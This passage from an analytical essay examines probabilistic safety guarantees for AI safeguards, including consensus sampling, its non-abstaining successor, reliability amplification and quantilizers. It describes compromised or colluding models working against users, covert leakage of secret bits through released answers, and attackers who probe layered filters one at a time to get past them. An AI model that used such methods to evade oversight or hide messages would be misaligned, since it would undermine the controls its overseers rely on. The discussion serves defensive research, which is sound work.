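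Combining several programs seems to offer a way around this. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million runs. If three programs each fail at that rate, and their failures are independent, two of the three will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. A system that takes a majority vote and runs once a second would then have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in any hour.

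But Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testers can't rule out the high end of that range by experiment, because they would have to measure how often two programs fail together. If the system is as reliable as its designers hope, these joint failures are about as rare as failures of the whole system, so measuring them takes just as long as measuring whole-system failures.

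### Attackers who can try again

These calculations treat failures as accidents, which is reasonable for a worn-out part or an unlucky input, but an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. If a filter misses one harmful prompt in a million, someone who finds that prompt can get past the filter every time. A filter gives little protection when people can test it repeatedly in secret, because an attacker can keep trying until a prompt gets through.

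Layered safeguards protect less than they seem to if an attacker can learn about them one at a time. Suppose three safeguards each let through one attempt in 100. Beating all three by luck would take about a million attempts. But if each refusal reveals which safeguard caused it, and a method that beats one safeguard keeps working, the attacker needs only about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. An overseer can make this harder by giving the same refusal every time and limiting each person's total attempts across all their accounts.

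Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, account for retries by measuring safety as the number of times a model can answer a given prompt before it produces something unsafe. Their method gives a lower limit on that number, with a guarantee of how often the limit will be right. Such guarantees usually assume that new prompts resemble those used to calibrate the method, but an attacker can choose prompts that don't.

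Paul Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box for dangerous AI, treats deliberate attacks as a separate problem from random failures. In *Universality and security amplification*, he looks for ways to combine AI agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He hopes the group can break a complicated message into pieces too simple to hide an attack.

### Consensus sampling

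Some methods limit the risk by how a system chooses its output, so nobody has to measure how often the parts fail together. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes one such method for a group of AI models, some of which may be working against their users.

The method uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. A person can't say how likely they were to write a particular paragraph, but a computer can calculate this for a model. Suppose that there are k models and the overseer believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The overseer also chooses a number of rounds, R. Each prompt then goes through these steps:

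1. The system picks one of the k models at random, and that model proposes an answer.
2. The system calculates how likely each of the k models was to give that answer.
3. It averages the s lowest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all k. This gives the probability with which it releases the answer.
4. If it doesn't release the answer, it starts again. After R unsuccessful rounds it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

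Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. In each round, the chance that the system proposes a particular answer is the average of the probabilities that all k models give it. Multiplying this by the fraction in step 3 gives the chance of releasing the answer in that round, which equals the average of the s lowest probabilities. A compromised model can raise its own probability for a harmful answer to 100%, but this can't push the average of the s lowest above the average for the safest s models. The risk over R rounds is at most R times the risk in one round.

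In an example with three models, A and B are safe and C is compromised. A and B each have a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer, and C always gives it. The overseer assumes that two models are safe.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of being proposed | Chance of release if proposed | Chance of release per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
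| Harmless answer 2 | 39.9% | 69.9% | 0% | 36.6% | 54.5% | 19.95% |
| Harmful answer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The system releases something in about 35% of rounds. With ten rounds, it abstains on 1.3% of prompts and gives the harmful answer on about 0.3%, below the guaranteed limit of 1%. Picking a model at random and releasing its answer would cause harm 33.4% of the time.

The overseer never has to define harm, because the guarantee holds for every possible set of harmful answers. The method is therefore useful against harms that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message or a deliberately hidden flaw in a program. An attacker would have to compromise more than k − s of the models in the same way to plant such a flaw.

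However, the system also rejects good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the only model to give a brilliant answer could also be malicious. They give the example of a method for generating random numbers that looked elegant and well designed, and that the US standards agency adopted. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had built in a back door.

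### What consensus sampling needs

The safe models have to agree often enough for the system to give answers. The overlap between two safe models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. In the example above, A and B overlap by 70%. Kalai and colleagues consider three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 20%, and show that the system abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. With ten rounds, this limit is 35%. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on harm from ten to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

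The overlap can be tiny for long answers, because two good writers rarely choose the same words. If the overlap shrank by 5% with every word, it would fall to about 0.6% after 100 words. Consensus sampling is therefore most promising for short answers, or for tasks where models can learn to write in a standard form. The guarantee on abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe, like the honest-majority condition in multi-party computation.

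The limit on harm applies to each prompt separately, so the risk accumulates with use. A compromised model can also influence which answer the system releases, and Kalai and colleagues show that this can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, where R is the number of rounds. With 15 rounds, that is 4 bits per answer, so a thousand answers could carry 4,000 bits, enough for a page of instructions in compressed form.

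The method gives no protection if all the models are unsafe, and jailbreaks often work on many models at once. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, said that a jailbreak might have a 5% chance of working on today's models. A bound of ten times that risk is 50%, which is a weak guarantee. The method works best against harms that a safe model would almost never cause.

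Consensus sampling needs models that agree on good answers but not on harmful ones, and whatever makes them agree on good answers may also make them agree on harmful ones. For example, two companies that train on the same flawed code might produce models that both suggest code with the same security hole, which consensus sampling would then readily release.

Kalai and colleagues also note that their definition of harm doesn't cover damage that arises from several interactions. Someone who splits a harmful task into harmless questions would therefore get harmless answers, and every model would approve them.

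### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, the algorithm selects the few rejected answers that came closest to release, then releases the one with the highest total probability across the k − s models most likely to produce it.

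The risk is then at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where Z is the chance that a round releases an answer and ρ is the chance that the final choice is harmful. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term is negligible because Z is greater than zero. That isn't enough, because Z also has to be fairly large compared with 1/R. If Z is 0.1% and there are ten rounds, (1 − Z)^R is still 99%, and the bound depends almost entirely on the final choice.

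Suppose we change the earlier example so that A and B each spread nearly all their probability over 100 harmless answers that the other never gives. A and B each still have a 0.1% chance of giving the harmful answer, and C still always gives it. Consensus sampling would abstain about 99% of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling would release the harmful answer about 98% of the time, because it is the only answer that more than one model can give, and C always gives it.

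In the researchers' own simulations, consensus sampling returned an answer from a safe model 20.4% of the time, returned one from an unsafe model 7.8% of the time, and abstained the remaining 71.8%. Its successor never abstained, and returned answers from safe models 82.9% of the time and from unsafe models 17.1%. The successor was more useful, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models, but it also gave users more than twice as many answers from unsafe models in total. When the unsafe models colluded, the successor returned their answers 32.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the original.

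An answer from an unsafe model isn't always harmful, so these figures don't measure harm directly. The successor may be a reasonable choice when failing to answer would cause serious problems and a bad answer is tolerable. If a single bad answer could be catastrophic, abstaining is much better.

### Reliability amplification and quantilizers

Christiano has also proposed reliability amplification, which combines copies of an AI that occasionally fails into a system that fails less often. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes this from capability amplification, which combines copies to solve harder problems.

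In the simplest version, three copies vote. If each fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

For copies that fail 1% of the time, this is about 0.03%. The gain can disappear in a long task, because one bad step may spoil the whole result. After about 34 such votes in a row, the total risk is back to 1%.

The weakest premise is that failures are independent and rare on every question. Copies of one model share all its blind spots, so independence is even less plausible for them than for different models. Voting also raises the failure rate on questions the model usually gets wrong. If three copies each have an independent 60% chance of failing, the majority fails about 65% of the time.

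Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, for AI systems that choose among plans. An AI that looks for the plan with the highest score may find one that scores well because it does something terrible. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI whose score depends on how much money it makes on the stock market but not on whether it causes a crash.

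Taylor's quantilizer takes plans from a fairly safe source, such as those that people would suggest, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If one human plan in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the chance that the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan is at most 1 in 10,000.

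According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if an overseer limits how much more likely any plan may become, no other method of choosing gives a higher expected score than this one.

The weakest premise is that the source is safe enough. If one human plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, q = 1% only limits the chance of catastrophe to 10%, and people may not know how often their plans would lead to disaster when a machine carries them out. The limit also weakens over a series of choices, because two choices with q = 1% can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as it was in the source.

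Quantilizers and consensus sampling both limit risk to a multiple of the risk from a baseline that people already trust. Neither is guaranteed to be safer than that baseline. Reliability amplification is, but only if failures are independent, and the experiments on programs and models give little reason to expect that they are.

### Conditions for any guarantee

A guarantee that the chance of a catastrophe is below some figure needs all of the following:

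- It has to state which harm it covers and over how many jobs or years. One in a million per job and one in a million per century are very different promises.
- Something in the system must already have a low failure rate, and the evidence for that rate must be stronger than a short series of clean tests.
- Either someone has measured how often the safeguards fail together, or the limit holds however closely their failures are related.
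- There must be a limit on the total number of attempts, including those that people make through new accounts.
- The premises must still hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, learns from refusals and controls some of the machines or models.
- The harmful job must have no way around the safeguards, whether through another provider, on a private computer, or by combining answers that were each safe to release.
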